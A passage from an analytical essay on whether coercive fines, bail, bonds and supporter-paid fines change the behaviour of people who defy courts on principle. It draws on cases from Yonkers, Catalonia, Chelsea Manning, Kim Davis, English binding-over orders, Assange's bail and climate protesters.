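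These sums accrued, but the city may have paid much less. The Los Angeles Times records only the $12,700 as paid, and Sand had said he might suspend the $192,000 if the council made a binding promise to obey. Figures in the millions for the cost to Yonkers are probably what the city owed rather than what it paid.

### Why two councillors changed their votes

The money already lost can't explain the surrender, because $2.6 million is less than 1 per cent of the city's annual budget. The council was reacting to the fines still to come, which the city manager estimated would put Yonkers out of business in about 75 days. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Spallone v. United States* (1990) describes an emergency plan for the city to close its libraries and parks, cut rubbish collection, remove school crossing guards and lay off about 447 employees, then another 1,100 over the following four weeks. This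 was mainly a price effect, although the fines fell on the city and not on the council members who were voting.

The personal fines had done little by comparison. Each of the four councillors paid $3,500 in the first week of August without giving in. They voted against the plan again in mid-August, as the Los Angeles Times' *Yonkers Rejects Desegregation 2nd Time* reports, though by then the appeals court had suspended the sanctions. When Longo and Chema switched, the personal fines were suspended and only the city was paying.

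The councillors also faced other threats. The governor had talked of removing them from office, a state board that controlled the city's spending had threatened criminal charges, and the Supreme Court had only postponed the question of jail. The mayor, who wanted the council to obey, had told reporters in August that only the threat of removal would make any difference (the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Delays Fines, Jail Terms in Bitter Yonkers Housing Bias Conflict*). He may have been partly right, but the timing still points to the city's fine as the main cause, because it was the only one of these threats that grew every day.

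The councillors also had political reasons to hold out. Fagan told the judge that his vote was an act of defiance and that "the people clearly wanted me to say no". Sand thought the four were competing to become political martyrs. In Becker's extended formula, v is the value of being penalised, which for the councillors came as votes.

Justice William Brennan described the result as a game of chicken. Each councillor might have wanted to save the city, but preferred that a colleague cast the unpopular vote. One switched vote would have passed the ordinance. Two men eventually switched, which meant that neither had to take all the blame.

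### The Supreme Court on personal fines

In January 1990 the Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that Sand should have fined the city alone first, and considered fining the councillors personally only if that failed within a reasonable time. Chief Justice William Rehnquist argued that councillors who vote for an ordinance to save the city from bankruptcy are weighing public interests, as legislators normally do, whereas personal fines push them to vote to save their own money. He added that threatening the city alone with the same schedule of fines in January 1988 had made the council agree to an earlier housing plan that same day.

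Brennan replied that the January vote had been much easier, because it only required the council to accept more than $10 million in federal money. By August the city's own lawyer could not tell Judge Sand that bankruptcy would change any votes. Personal fines would have made martyrdom less attractive to council members. Brennan also pointed out that fines on a city hurt the people who use its services, many of them poor, so a judge has good reason to want a quick result.

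Events support Rehnquist's view that the city's fine could work by itself. They do not show that personal fines were useless, since the councillors paid only $500 a day for a week. Brennan himself noted that fining the city had the advantage of giving councillors a public-spirited excuse for obeying. Longo and Chema could tell voters that they still opposed the housing but would not let the city go bankrupt over it.

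The fine produced a vote but little housing. Within a month the council was resisting again, and Sand chose a building site himself (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988). The following March, the four councillors voted to spend about $300,000 of the city's money on their own legal costs (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1989). In November 1989 Spallone won the election for mayor after promising to keep resisting. When the Supreme Court ruled two months later, the city had built no new public housing. By 1992 it had complied only with the order to build 200 units (Education Week, 1992). A daily fine can compel a single act, such as a vote, but the judge has to compel each later act separately.

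### Catalonia, 2017

On 6 September 2017 the Catalan parliament passed a law for an independence referendum on 1 October. It appointed five full members and two substitutes to a central electoral board. Spain's Constitutional Court suspended the law and the appointments the next day, and ordered the members to stop. They carried on, appointing 15 people to five regional boards and approving the size of the ballot papers and a manual for polling staff.

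On 20 September the court turned to fines. Spanish law allows it to impose coercive fines of €3,000 to €30,000 and to repeat them until the person obeys. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 126/2017* (2017) fined the seven central members €12,000 a day each and the 15 regional members €6,000 a day each, a total of €174,000 a day. The first fine would fall due at 10 a.m. on the day after the official gazette published the order. To stop the fines, members had to resign, revoke their decisions and inform everyone who had received them.

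The court based the amounts on each person's role, the urgency, and the seriousness of the disobedience. It did not discuss anyone's income, though an American judge would have had to. A member of the central board who held out until the vote would have owed roughly €108,000.

The court received resignation letters from all 22 members on 21 and 22 September. One regional member, María Carme Vilanova, had already turned down her appointment as soon as she read about it in the press, and the court cancelled her fine. The Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 151/2017* (2017) lifted the other 21 fines in November, noting that the members had resigned within hours of publication. One of them, Montserrat Aumatell, still took Spain to the European Court of Human Rights. That court rejected her complaint partly because nobody had taken any money from her, according to ECHRCaseLaw's summary, *The referendum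 in Catalonia, the fines in the electoral committee*.

The members resigned before paying anything, which makes the case unusually good evidence of a price effect. They had spent about two weeks ignoring the court's earlier orders, which threatened legal consequences but no daily fine.

The fines may not fully explain the resignations, because the order that imposed them also referred all 22 people for possible prosecution, and we can't fully separate the two effects. Prosecutors had already filed a criminal complaint against the five full members of the central board on 14 September, but it had not made them resign in the week before the fines. The substitutes, whom the complaint did not cover, left at the same time as everyone else. Most members also claimed that they had never personally received the earlier orders. The court did not believe them, because its orders had appeared in the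 official gazette and dominated the news. If some were telling the truth, their earlier defiance was less deliberate than it looks.

Members could resign without giving up their political views or saying that the referendum was wrong. Their lawyers told the court that they fully accepted the order, then asked it to annul the fines and complained that it had interfered with their right to take part in public affairs.

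The fines made the people who received them obey, but the referendum took place anyway. Although the court had described the central board as essential to the vote, the Catalan government and thousands of volunteers went ahead without it. Three of the judges had doubted that the fines would be effective, arguing that a coercive fine suits an order to do something, or to undo something already done, better than an order to refrain. They also thought that money was a poor way to settle a political conflict.

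The Constitutional Court said that these fines were not a punishment, but the European Court classified Aumatell's fine as criminal in nature, which brings stronger rights to a fair hearing. A daily sum large enough to force a quick decision can look like a punishment to the person facing it, whatever its legal purpose.

### Chelsea Manning, 2019 to 2020

Chelsea Manning, a former US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks nearly 750,000 military and diplomatic documents, and a court martial convicted her in 2013. In 2019 a federal grand jury in Virginia that was investigating WikiLeaks ordered her to testify. She refused on principle and said she had already told the court martial everything she knew.

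On 16 May 2019 Judge Anthony Trenga sent Chelsea Manning to jail and added a fine of $500 a day after 30 days, rising to $1,000 a day after 60. She never testified, and when she left jail on 12 March 2020 she owed $256,000, for 30 days at $500 and 241 days at $1,000. Press accounts often give the rate as $1,000 a day, which would have produced about $300,000 over the whole period.

Manning's lawyers had asked Judge Trenga to release her, arguing that nothing would ever make her talk, and a hearing was set for 13 March. She attempted suicide two days before it. The Intercept's *Chelsea Manning Ordered Free From Prison*, a commentary sympathetic to her, argues that the court should have recognised long before then that she could not be coerced. Trenga released her without having to decide that question, because the grand jury had finished its work and no longer needed her.

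The judge still made Chelsea Manning pay the fines. *Chelsea Manning Released from Jail … with a Massive Fine* (emptywheel blog, 2020) quotes his explanation that collecting them was "necessary to the coercive purpose" of the contempt order. But collecting them could no longer coerce Manning, since nobody wanted her testimony any more. The best argument for his decision is that future witnesses would ignore daily fines if courts always cancelled them at the end. However, using one person's debt to influence other people is ordinary deterrence, which the rules of civil contempt are meant to keep separate from coercion.

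*Help Chelsea Manning Pay Her Court Fines* (Wright), a fundraising page that a friend set up, says that Manning could not find the money herself. If so, she became judgment-proof at some point in 2019, and each further $1,000 added to a debt she could not pay. The fine was also much milder than jail, and someone willing to spend ten months in jail to avoid testifying is unlikely to change her mind because of a fine.

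The page raised $266,727 from 6,905 donors, an average of about $39. It reached its target in just under 47 hours, according to a reader's comment on the emptywheel article. Manning therefore spent most of a year in jail but lost very little money. The donations began only after her release, so they can't explain why she held out, unless she had expected such help.

### Kim Davis, 2015

Kim Davis was the elected clerk of Rowan County, Kentucky. After the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, she stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone because she believed that issuing them to same-sex couples would violate her Christian faith. Judge David Bunning ordered her to resume, and she refused.

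The couples who had sued Clerk Kim Davis asked Judge David Bunning to fine her and not to jail her, but he jailed her on 3 September. He doubted that a fine would change her mind, and NKyTribune's *Judge David Bunning sends Clerk Kim Davis directly to jail for contempt* reports that he ruled one out because her supporters were planning to raise the money. Bunning was applying the test from *United Mine Workers*, under which a judge considers whether a sanction is likely to work.

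His prediction was reasonable, but he never tried a fine, so the case is not evidence that fines fail. He could also have set a fine that outgrew the donations. The money Manning's supporters raised would have lasted only until the eleventh day against a fine that started at $100 and doubled daily.

Davis's deputies began issuing licences to couples the day after she went to jail, and Bunning released her after five days on condition that she did not interfere. She had not changed her mind or signed a licence herself, so jail worked more by getting her out of the way than by coercing her.

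### What separated the people who gave in from those who did not

The table treats the two Yonkers fines separately because they fell on different people.

| Fine | Who bore the loss | Size against their means | Way to obey without recanting | Could others pay? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yonkers, on the city | Taxpayers, city staff and residents | Up to $1 million a day, more than the average daily budget | Yes, by voting to save the city from bankruptcy | Not on that scale | Two councillors changed their votes |
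| Yonkers, on councillors | The four who voted no | $500 a day for a week | The same | The city later paid towards their legal costs | No change that week |
| Catalonia | 22 board members, though none paid | €6,000 or €12,000 a day, ruinous for most people within weeks | Yes, by resigning | Possibly, but there was little time | Resignations within hours; the vote went ahead |
| Manning | Manning, then donors | Up to $1,000 a day, more than she could pay | No | Yes, and they did | No testimony |
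| Davis | Nobody, because the judge chose jail | No fine | Yes, by letting deputies act | Yes, and they planned to | Deputies issued the licences |

The people who gave in faced sums that would have become unbearable within days or weeks, and they could obey without giving up their beliefs. Manning could not, because the court wanted testimony that only she could provide, and she thought providing it was wrong. The personal fines in Yonkers suggest that being able to obey without giving up one's beliefs is not enough when the fine is small, since the councillors could have given the same public excuse in the first week of August and did not. But that test lasted only seven days, and the threat to the city had hardly begun to grow.

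The comparison can't show which of these features mattered most, because they tend to occur together. The heaviest fines fell on people who had a way out, and the person with no way out also had little money and thousands of supporters. A better test would be the case of a wealthy witness with no donors who faced a doubling fine, or an official who could resign but faced only a few hundred dollars a day. Three of the cases also involve people in public posts, who can step down or delegate as a private objector cannot. None involves a campaigning organisation such as Operation Rescue, which also ran up contempt fines.

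Four well-known cases can't show how often coercive fines work, because cases become famous when someone resists in public, and a person who obeys after the first warning rarely makes the news. In January 1988, the Yonkers council gave in on the same day it was threatened with the fines it would face again that summer, and that episode now gets little attention compared with the summer crisis. The four cases do show that a large enough fine will stop some people who defy a court on principle, while others will hold out despite losing a quarter of a million dollars and spending ten months in jail.

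Judges can sometimes get the result without the person's cooperation. In Rowan County, other people could issue the licences. In Yonkers, Sand considered treating the ordinance as if the council had passed it, or giving the council's powers over housing to a commission. He rejected both, partly because the city objected to a commission and partly because developers would be reluctant to invest in housing that the council was still fighting. He needed the councillors' continuing support, but the fine could only make them vote for the ordinance.

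## Do bail, bonds and suspended penalties hold people to a promise?

A coercive fine begins after someone has disobeyed a court. With bail, bonds and suspended penalties, the court decides in advance what the person will lose and takes it only if they break a condition. On Becker's account, a £100 bond simply adds £100 to the penalty for the next offence, and the person should offend if b still exceeds the expected cost. But someone who signs a bond also gives their word, and sometimes a friend's money is at stake instead of their own. People who break the law openly and on principle may care more about keeping their word or protecting their friend than about the sum.

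A bond can also get around the judgment-proof problem, but only if the court takes cash in advance. A recognisance is a promise to pay later, so people with no savings can sign one for any amount and still have nothing for the court to collect.

### Binding over

English magistrates can "bind over" a person, which means ordering them to promise to keep the peace for a period the magistrates choose or forfeit a sum of money. The power comes partly from the Justices of the Peace Act 1361 and partly from the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Steel and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1998), magistrates using the 1980 Act must find that the person caused a breach of the peace, or was likely to, and that there is a real risk of another. The older powers are broader and cover even witnesses and acquitted defendants.

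People who break the promise after signing lose the sum. Refusing to sign can lead to prison, for up to six months under the 1980 Act and with no fixed limit under the older powers. A prisoner held under the Act can leave early by agreeing to sign. In 1994 the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, recommended abolishing binding over, partly because it considered prison for refusing anomalous, but Parliament kept the power.

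### The suffragettes

Campaigners for women's votes refused to make such promises from early on. In October 1906 police arrested ten women after a protest in the lobby of the House of Commons. The magistrate would have let them go if they had agreed to keep the peace for six months, but they chose two months in prison. Two years later Emmeline Pankhurst, her daughter Christabel and Flora Drummond published a leaflet inviting the public to help them "rush" the Commons. The court ordered all three to find sureties for their good behaviour. They refused, so the court sent Christabel to prison for ten weeks and the other two for three months.

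The Pankhursts' organisation had wealthy supporters who could have stood surety, so poverty can't explain the refusals of 1908. A promise to behave would have forced the movement's leaders to leave the campaign or break their word. In 1913 the former MP George Lansbury also refused to find sureties, after a speech in support of the militants. He went on hunger strike in prison, and the authorities released him within days.

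All of these people had an audience, and prison gave them publicity that signing a form would not have. Their cases don't show what less prominent suffragettes did when a magistrate offered them the same choice.

### A hundred pounds or 28 days

In August 1992 Helen Steel joined about 60 people disrupting a grouse shoot in Yorkshire. Police arrested her for walking in front of a man as he raised his shotgun. The Crown Court fined her £70 and ordered her to promise to keep the peace for 12 months and to forfeit £100 if she broke the promise. She refused and got 28 days in prison. Rebecca Lush, who had stood under the bucket of a digger to obstruct a motorway extension in London, refused the same terms and got seven days.

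If Steel had signed and then protested again, she would have risked £100 on top of any penalty for the new offence. Refusing to sign meant certain prison. Judged by the penalties alone, signing was the better option whether she meant to stop or carry on, so something other than the money must explain why she refused.

The European Court of Human Rights thought that the English court could reasonably take Steel's refusal to mean that she considered her protest justified and intended to continue. It held, by five votes to four, that the measures against her did not violate her freedom of expression. Two of the dissenting judges said she refused because she thought the undertaking too vague. Their explanation is plausible, since the order required her "to be of good behaviour", a phrase that the majority itself called particularly imprecise. Steel may have both objected to the wording and intended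 to go back to the moors.

A year later, the vagueness was decisive in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hashman and Harrup v. the United Kingdom* (1999). Joseph Hashman had blown a hunting horn and Wanda Harrup had shouted to distract the hounds of a fox hunt. Magistrates bound them over for 12 months in the sum of £100. On appeal, the Crown Court found that they had not breached the peace, but kept the order because it thought that most people would consider their conduct wrong and that the pair would repeat it. The European Court held by 16 votes to 1 that the order was too vague for them to know what to avoid, and so violated their freedom of expression. It awarded them £6,000 in costs.

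The judgment does not record either of them refusing to sign or forfeiting the £100. The bond may have worked, or nobody may have caught them at another hunt that year. In response to the ruling, the government said it would consider how to advise courts on using the power (Hansard, 1999). English courts must now name the specific conduct the person has to avoid. A protester who refuses to sign an order like that can less easily blame the wording, so the refusal is better evidence of what they plan to do.

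### What a refusal tells a court

A court learns that someone has broken a promise only after another offence, but an offender who refuses to promise warns the court before doing any further harm, and is punished for it. This warning is useful, but it misses offenders who are willing to promise falsely. Suppose that magistrates offer a bond to 100 protesters, of whom 60 mean to stop and 40 mean to carry on. Five of the 60 refuse because they dislike the wording. Of the 40, 15 refuse because they won't make a promise they expect to break, and the other 25 sign anyway. Three-quarters of the 20 who refuse would have carried on, against 31 per cent of the 80 who sign. Refusal therefore helps the magistrates identify who is likely to carry on, but when they jail those who refuse, they still release the 25 who signed without meaning to keep their promise, who outnumber the 15 jailed for declining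 to make a false one.

Burglars rarely object to promising not to reoffend, so refusals would hardly matter with them. Civil disobedients want the public to believe they are sincere, and breaking a signed promise damages that belief in a way that breaking a law they openly reject does not. This is probably why the famous cases involve people who refused to sign, not people who forfeited a bond. It also suggests that even a £100 bond could hold a protester who does sign, because of the promise rather than the money, but these cases can't test that.

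### When friends stand surety

Standing surety for a friend works only if the defendant cares about the friend's savings, or if the friend keeps a close enough watch.

In December 2010 an English court granted bail to Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, while he fought extradition to Sweden. Prosecutors there wanted to question him about alleged sexual offences, which he denied. Supporters lodged £200,000 in cash, and nine people stood surety for another £140,000. On 19 June 2012, after the Supreme Court had rejected his appeal, Assange walked into Ecuador's embassy in London and asked for asylum.

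The supporters lost the £200,000. In October the chief magistrate, Howard Riddle, ordered the nine sureties to pay £93,500 of what they had pledged, in amounts from £3,500 to £15,000. They included the Nobel prize-winning biologist John Sulston and the journalist Vaughan Smith, who had let Assange stay at his house. Smith told the court that they believed they had done the right thing. Riddle accepted that they had acted in good faith but held that they had failed in their basic duty to make sure Assange surrendered. Jemima Khan, who had provided some of the bail money, said she had expected him to face the allegations.

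The £293,500 that other people put up did not stop Assange from breaking his bail. He said he feared that Sweden would pass him on to the United States, where he might face many years in prison, and a businessman with the same fear might have done the same. Assange did keep to his bail for 18 months, while he could still appeal. The money may have helped to hold him during that time, or he may have had no reason to flee yet.

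Bail did not keep Paul Watson, the founder of the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd, in Germany. German police arrested him in May 2012 at Costa Rica's request, over a confrontation with a shark-fishing crew ten years earlier. A Frankfurt court set bail at €250,000 and ordered him to report to the police every day. He left the country in July, and the court kept the money. Watson said that Japan was also seeking his extradition and that he could do more for whales at sea than in prison. He was back with the fleet by the end of the year. If supporters provided the bail, their loss gave him little reason to stay, because they mostly wanted him at sea.

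These are only two cases, and both were reported because the men left. Activists who attend their hearings get their money back, which is rarely reported.

### Bail for ordinary defendants

There is better evidence on defendants who were not acting for a cause. In February 2018 Philadelphia's new district attorney announced that his office would stop asking for cash bail for 25 less serious offences. Ouss and Stevenson (2023), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, compared defendants charged with those offences with defendants the policy did not cover. Releases without money at stake rose by about a fifth, while the number of people in jail before trial hardly changed. The policy therefore mainly affected people who would have been released anyway, and the main change for them was that they no longer had a deposit to lose. Ouss and Stevenson found no detectable increase in missed hearings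 or new offences.

This is close to a clean test of the price effect, which was too small to detect. But the sums were low, often a few hundred dollars paid in cash, so we can't infer much from the result about bail of €250,000. Ordinary defendants also tend to miss court because they forget, can't get time off work or misread the notice, and a deposit does little to prevent that. Their situation differs from that of Watson and Assange, who knew where they were required to be.

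People may be more likely to keep a promise when a third party has money at stake. Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, found that American defendants whose bail came from a commercial bondsman were 28 per cent less likely to miss court than similar defendants released on their own promise. But bondsmen also send people to bring back clients who flee. Assange's sureties could hardly have removed him from an embassy, and some didn't want to.

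### Cuadrilla and the suspended prison term

English judges now usually give protesters who break a court order a short suspended prison sentence rather than relying on a sum of money. The protesters serve it only if they break the order again. The reasoning comes from the Court of Appeal's *Cuadrilla Bowland v Lawrie* (2020). In July 2018 Katrina Lawrie, Lee Walsh and Christopher Wilson breached an injunction by lying across the entrance to a fracking site in Lancashire with their arms locked together in tubes. Police took about six and a half hours to clear them. A judge gave each of them four weeks, suspended for two years, and gave Lawrie a further two months for stepping in front of a lorry.

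Lord Justice Leggatt upheld the four weeks and cut Lawrie's two months to the same length. He said orders would be "toothless" if courts could never use prison, particularly against people who can't afford a fine. But he thought courts should usually suspend the term. In his view, protesters who act openly and limit the harm they do deserve less punishment than other offenders, and since most of them otherwise obey the law, a lighter penalty should be enough to deter them. He also described the sanction as part of a dialogue, in which the court shows restraint and expects the protester to obey the order in return.

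That last claim is a prediction about behaviour, and Leggatt offered no figures for it. The three defendants seemed unlikely to bear it out, since they had expressed no remorse and given no sign that they would stop. Their later conduct would be hard to interpret anyway, because the government halted fracking in England in November 2019, two months after the judge passed the suspended terms, and they had little left to blockade.

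### Did later protesters keep their side of the bargain?

The High Court's *NHL v Springorum and others* (2022) covers the contempt cases that followed Insulate Britain's M25 protests. Two judgments from September 2022 cover a blockade of Kingsbury oil terminal in Warwickshire. Some people appear in more than one row.

| Hearing | People in contempt | Prison at once | Suspended | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
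| M25, November 2021 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Protests were continuing, and the judges saw no reason to expect obedience |
| M25, December 2021 | 9 | 2 | 7 | Protests had ended, and a dialogue had begun |
| M25, February 2022 | 16 | 5 | 11 | No new protests, and no stated plan to breach the order again |
| Kingsbury, September 2022 | 5 | 0 | 5 | First breach of that injunction |

Judges mostly suspended prison terms for people they already expected to comply. If these people later behaved better than those who went to prison, the way judges selected them could explain the difference as easily as the leniency could. The M25 protests had also ended before the first of these suspended orders, so the orders can't have ended them.

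The February hearing immediately tested the idea of a dialogue. On the first morning, the lawyer for Diana Warner, a former GP who had already served one term, offered the court her sincere undertaking not to breach the order again. That afternoon, she and three other defendants glued themselves to the ground outside the building instead of attending. All four went straight to prison. Warner's undertaking was about the motorway, so strictly speaking she had not broken it.

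Ruth Jarman told the judges that she could not promise she wouldn't do it again, but they still suspended her 30-day term. Helen Steel had gone to prison for withholding much the same promise. Defendants do not have to sign anything to receive a suspended term, so a court that uses one does not have to punish them for being candid about their plans.

It is harder to establish what happened after the suspended orders. In September 2022 a Ruth Jarman was among 51 people police arrested for blocking the road into Kingsbury. In *North Warwickshire Borough Council v Diane Hekt & Anor* (2022), the High Court gave her and Diane Hekt suspended terms, on condition that they obeyed the Kingsbury injunction for two years. A Diane Hekt later received a penalty over protests on the M25 that November, about seven weeks after the Kingsbury hearing. None of the judgments confirms that these are the same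 two women. If they are, neither necessarily broke the condition of her suspended term, because each condition covered one site and the next protest was at another. A suspended term might then protect a particular motorway or oil terminal without reducing the number of offences.

In *North Warwickshire Borough Council v Pamela Williams & Ors* (2022), the High Court sentenced three more people from the same blockade, two former teachers and a former civil servant. Each got 25 days in prison, suspended for two years, and had to pay £412.46 in costs at £25 a month. Nearly all the deterrent in such a sentence comes from the threat of prison, so even perfect compliance would be little evidence of how well financial penalties work. None of these courts imposed a suspended fine.

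Two other Kingsbury cases suggest that conditional release may not be enough. In the High Court's *North Warwickshire Borough Council v Charlesworth* (2022), a court had bailed a protester on 28 April on condition that they obeyed the injunction and returned on 4 May. The protester skipped the hearing that day and went to the terminal with a placard. Sarah Benn, a GP, took part in three protests there in 2022 and went to prison for 32 days, according to BBC News' *GP suspended after climate protests loses appeal*. A tribunal later suspended her medical licence for five months, which could easily cost a working doctor more than any bond in this section.

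Judges have since checked whether Leggatt's expectation holds for each defendant. In the High Court's *National Highways Limited v Aaron Gunning & Ors* (2024), Mr Justice Soole wrote that leniency makes sense where there is a realistic prospect that it will deter further lawbreaking, and that in some cases there is none. National Highways seems to make a similar judgment when deciding whose promises to accept. GB News reported that at one hearing over the M25, 11 Just Stop Oil supporters signed a pledge to take no further action, but six others, who had been named in the earlier Insulate Britain injunction, were not offered the pledge.

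All 14 defendants in the 2024 case offered undertakings to stay off National Highways' roads for two years, but they gave up little by promising, and the court had little to threaten them with if they refused. They made the offers about 19 months after the protests, and only one of them had known about the injunction before climbing a gantry. The company dropped its case against 12 of the others in return for their promises, and Soole said he would have imposed no penalty on those 12 even without an agreement.

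## What happens when supporters pay the fine?

Assange's sureties pledged their money before he broke his bail. More often, supporters pay after a court has set the sum. If they cover all of it, the offender loses no money and the price effect disappears. But if the movement would otherwise have spent that money on campaigning, the budget effect moves from the offender to the group.

A fund that collects 100,000 a year can pay ten fines of 10,000. Members who expect it to pay have no financial reason to avoid being fined, but the eleventh person fined that year must pay alone, and by then the fund has nothing left for lawyers or leaflets. The fund can avoid running out by choosing whom to help, or by using each fine to raise more money. If every fine brings in 12,000, the group gains 2,000 per fine. But a supporter who gives 50 towards fines and cancels a 50 donation to the campaign has added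 nothing, so the amount a fund raises can overstate what the movement has gained.

### Rachid Nekkaz

Rachid Nekkaz, who made his money in internet start-ups and property, announced in 2010 that he would set aside €1 million to pay the fines of women who wore the full-face veil in France. By April 2016 he had paid 1,089 fines there and 259 in Belgium, and had spent €235,000 on fines and legal fees, according to DW's *Burqa divide widens in France* (2016). He doesn't think women should wear the veil, but he supports their right to choose. He refuses to pay fines issued in shopping centres or public buildings, or the fines of women who insult or attack the police. Each woman must also promise in writing to reject violence and radicalism, according to NDTV's *Wealthy Businessman Says He's Paid $278,000 In Burqa Ban Fines* (2016).

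His French total equals 70 per cent of the 1,546 fines in the official count, but that count stops in August 2015. If police went on issuing about 25 a month, his share by April 2016 was nearer 63 per cent. The known gaps in the official count mean the true share could be higher or lower.

The figure of 1,089 also comes from Nekkaz himself. The sociologist Agnès De Féo told NDTV that she believed he had paid at first, but that the women she knew thought he broke his promises. Two had asked him for help and heard nothing. A third described a friend who faced harassment after Nekkaz publicised her case. These complaints suggest that some women went without help, but they can't show how many.

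Nekkaz believes his money worked. He said in August 2016 that women were no longer afraid to wear the veil and that more wore it than in 2011. Of the 583 women he was in touch with, he counted 241 as repeat offenders. But he didn't say how many women wore the veil in either year, and women with several fines had the most reason to contact him.

The case is a poor test of what happens when someone else pays, because a woman who always wore the veil risked only about €53 a year even without his offer. His fund was also unlikely to run out. A million euros would cover more than 6,600 fines at the maximum of €150, or about 17 years of fines at the 2014 rate, the highest on record. And his offer helped only women who knew about it and trusted him. Djamila, who stayed at home partly to spare her husband the fines, was evidently not relying on Nekkaz to pay them.

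### The French ban on collections

Article 40 of France's press law of 1881 makes it an offence to open or publicly announce a collection to pay someone's court-imposed fines, costs or damages. The article originally left out the least serious class of offences, which includes covering the face. In its reply to Meunier in December 2016, the interior ministry said that a government amendment, adopted as part of a bill on equality and citizenship, would extend the article to these offences. The ministry expected the change to be particularly useful for enforcing the face-covering ban.

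An earlier amendment in the Assemblée nationale instead targeted fare dodgers who ran mutual funds to pay one another's fines. Some of these funds did not cover fines from the busiest Paris metro stations at rush hour.

It is unclear whether any court has applied the extended ban to Nekkaz or anyone else. He seems to have used his own fortune, which a ban on collections may not cover. Any effect of the ban on veil-wearing would be hard to detect because police fines had been falling since 2014.

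Climate activists have had to work out what the article still allows. Extinction Rebellion France's *Peut-on faire une collecte de fond pour payer des amendes/frais juridiques ?* advises that supporters may not appeal for money to pay fines on a website, on social media or at a public meeting, or even announce that they have paid. Quietly helping someone who can't afford a fine appears to be allowed under its reading, even with money raised for the movement in general. If that reading is right, the law mainly stops fines from attracting publicity and new donors. Established movements with regular income could keep paying fines, but it would rule this out for small groups that depend on appeals to strangers.

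### The War Tax Resisters Penalty Fund

Some American pacifists refuse to pay all or part of their income tax because it funds the military. When the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) catches up with them, it takes the tax along with penalties and interest. In 1982, 83 supporters shared a bill of $463.14 for a few resisters, less than $6 each, and the arrangement became permanent. NWTRCC's *War Tax Resisters Penalty Fund*, a page from the movement's national coordinating committee, sets out the rules:

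- Applicants send their IRS correspondence, proof that the IRS has moved to collect, and letters or a statement showing that they refused on grounds of conscience.
- About three times a year, the board adds up the approved claims and divides the total by the number of active supporters.
- If a share comes to more than $30, the fund asks for $30 and carries the rest over to the next appeal.

The fund repays penalties and interest but not the tax itself, so even a fully reimbursed resister has paid the original bill, only later. Waging Nonviolence's *Protecting war tax resistance strengthens antiwar movement* (2016) argues that this reimbursement makes it easier for people to start resisting. Leeds (2017), in *War Tax Resisters’ Penalty Fund*, writes that penalties and interest can reach 25 per cent of the tax for many resisters, and that long refusals cost more. An appeal by the War Tax Resisters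 Penalty Fund (2018) gives the example of Glenn, who received his first IRS letter in 1985. In 2003 the IRS took $18,427 from his wages, of which $10,943 was penalties and interest. Truthout puts the number of subscribers at about 220. If each gave $30, an appeal would raise about $6,600, so Glenn's claim would have used up one appeal and most of a second.

The organisers told Truthout that they had repaid almost everyone who asked, and that they had more trouble finding resisters to reimburse than finding money. The fund has paid out about $250,000 in more than 40 years, or roughly $6,000 a year. If fear of penalties were the main thing holding people back, the promise of repayment should have attracted more resisters. Some who qualify may not ask, and repayment doesn't prevent years of official letters or the seizure of wages. The fund probably helps a few committed people continue but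 doesn't recruit many new ones.

### The Catalan solidarity fund

In 2017 two Catalan pro-independence organisations, the Catalan National Assembly and Òmnium Cultural, set up the Caixa de Solidaritat, or solidarity fund. According to the fund's *Solidaritat amb les persones represaliades polítiques*, it helps people who get into legal trouble through actions that pro-independence groups or parties initiated, or that follow from the 2017 referendum. Most of the large demands it met were for repayment of public money rather than fines. Spain's Court of Auditors, which checks public spending, wanted former officials to repay what they had spent on an unofficial independence vote in 2014.

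That September, the court gave the former Catalan president Artur Mas 15 days to produce €5.25 million or lose his savings and property. Unilateral's *La caixa de solidaritat superarà, avui, els dos milions d’euros en donacions* (2017) reported that donations were close to €2 million as the news spread. The demand probably brought in money, but the referendum was only days away and would have attracted donations by itself.

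A few days earlier, the 22 members of the referendum's electoral boards had resigned to avoid fines totalling €174,000 a day. Two million euros would have covered those fines for 11 days, long enough to reach the vote, but would have left nothing for Mas. A fund of that size could therefore cover steep daily fines for only a short time, and would leave other people without help.

| Demand | Sum | Who covered it |
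|---|---|---|
| Court of Auditors, for the 2014 vote | About €5.2 million | The solidarity fund, which paid the last €2 million in August 2019 |
| A Barcelona court, as security in a case against independence officials | €5.8 million | The solidarity fund, which paid the last €700,000 in August 2019 |
| Court of Auditors, for foreign policy spending | €5.4 million | A public guarantee, from 2021 |

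The first two cases cost the fund €11 million, according to Ara's *Caixa de Solidaritat pays 9N fine in full* (2019). When the fund could not raise the €5.8 million in time, the Barcelona court, which had refused to accept the defendants' homes as security, froze their bank accounts. The fund was also supporting about 300 other people in 2021, according to Unilateral (2021). We don't know how much of the €11 million donors would otherwise have given to the campaign, so the movement could have lost anything from very little to the full sum.

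Some 40 former officials received the third demand in mid-2021 and had 15 days to pay (VilaWeb's *Spain’s Court of Auditors maintains multi-million euro fine for former Catalan officials* (2021)). This time the Catalan government sought a guarantee for them instead of leaving them to rely on donors. El Temps' *La història desconeguda de l'aval que va «salvar» els perseguits* describes how the economy minister, Jaume Giró, approached five banks, which all declined. The government then created a €10 million public fund to guarantee such claims against public servants until a final judgment, which moved the risk from the officials to taxpayers. Few movements could copy this, because few run a government. In October 2026 the Court of Auditors applied an amnesty to 35 former officials and released guarantees of more than €4.2 million, as El Plural's *El Tribunal de Cuentas aplica la amnistía a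 Puigdemont* (2026) reports.

### January 6 defendants and their donors

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump broke into the US Capitol while Congress was confirming his election defeat. Dozens of those charged later raised money online, often as "political prisoners". In response, prosecutors asked judges for fines to offset the donations.

According to a May 2023 Associated Press count in CTV News' *Jan. 6 rioters are raking in thousands in donations*, prosecutors had asked for more than $390,000 in fines from at least 21 defendants since January of that year, or about $18,600 each. Over the same months, judges fined 33 defendants at least $124,127, or about $3,800 each. The two groups can't be identical, so these averages don't show how often judges granted prosecutors' requests, but they clearly did not grant all of them.

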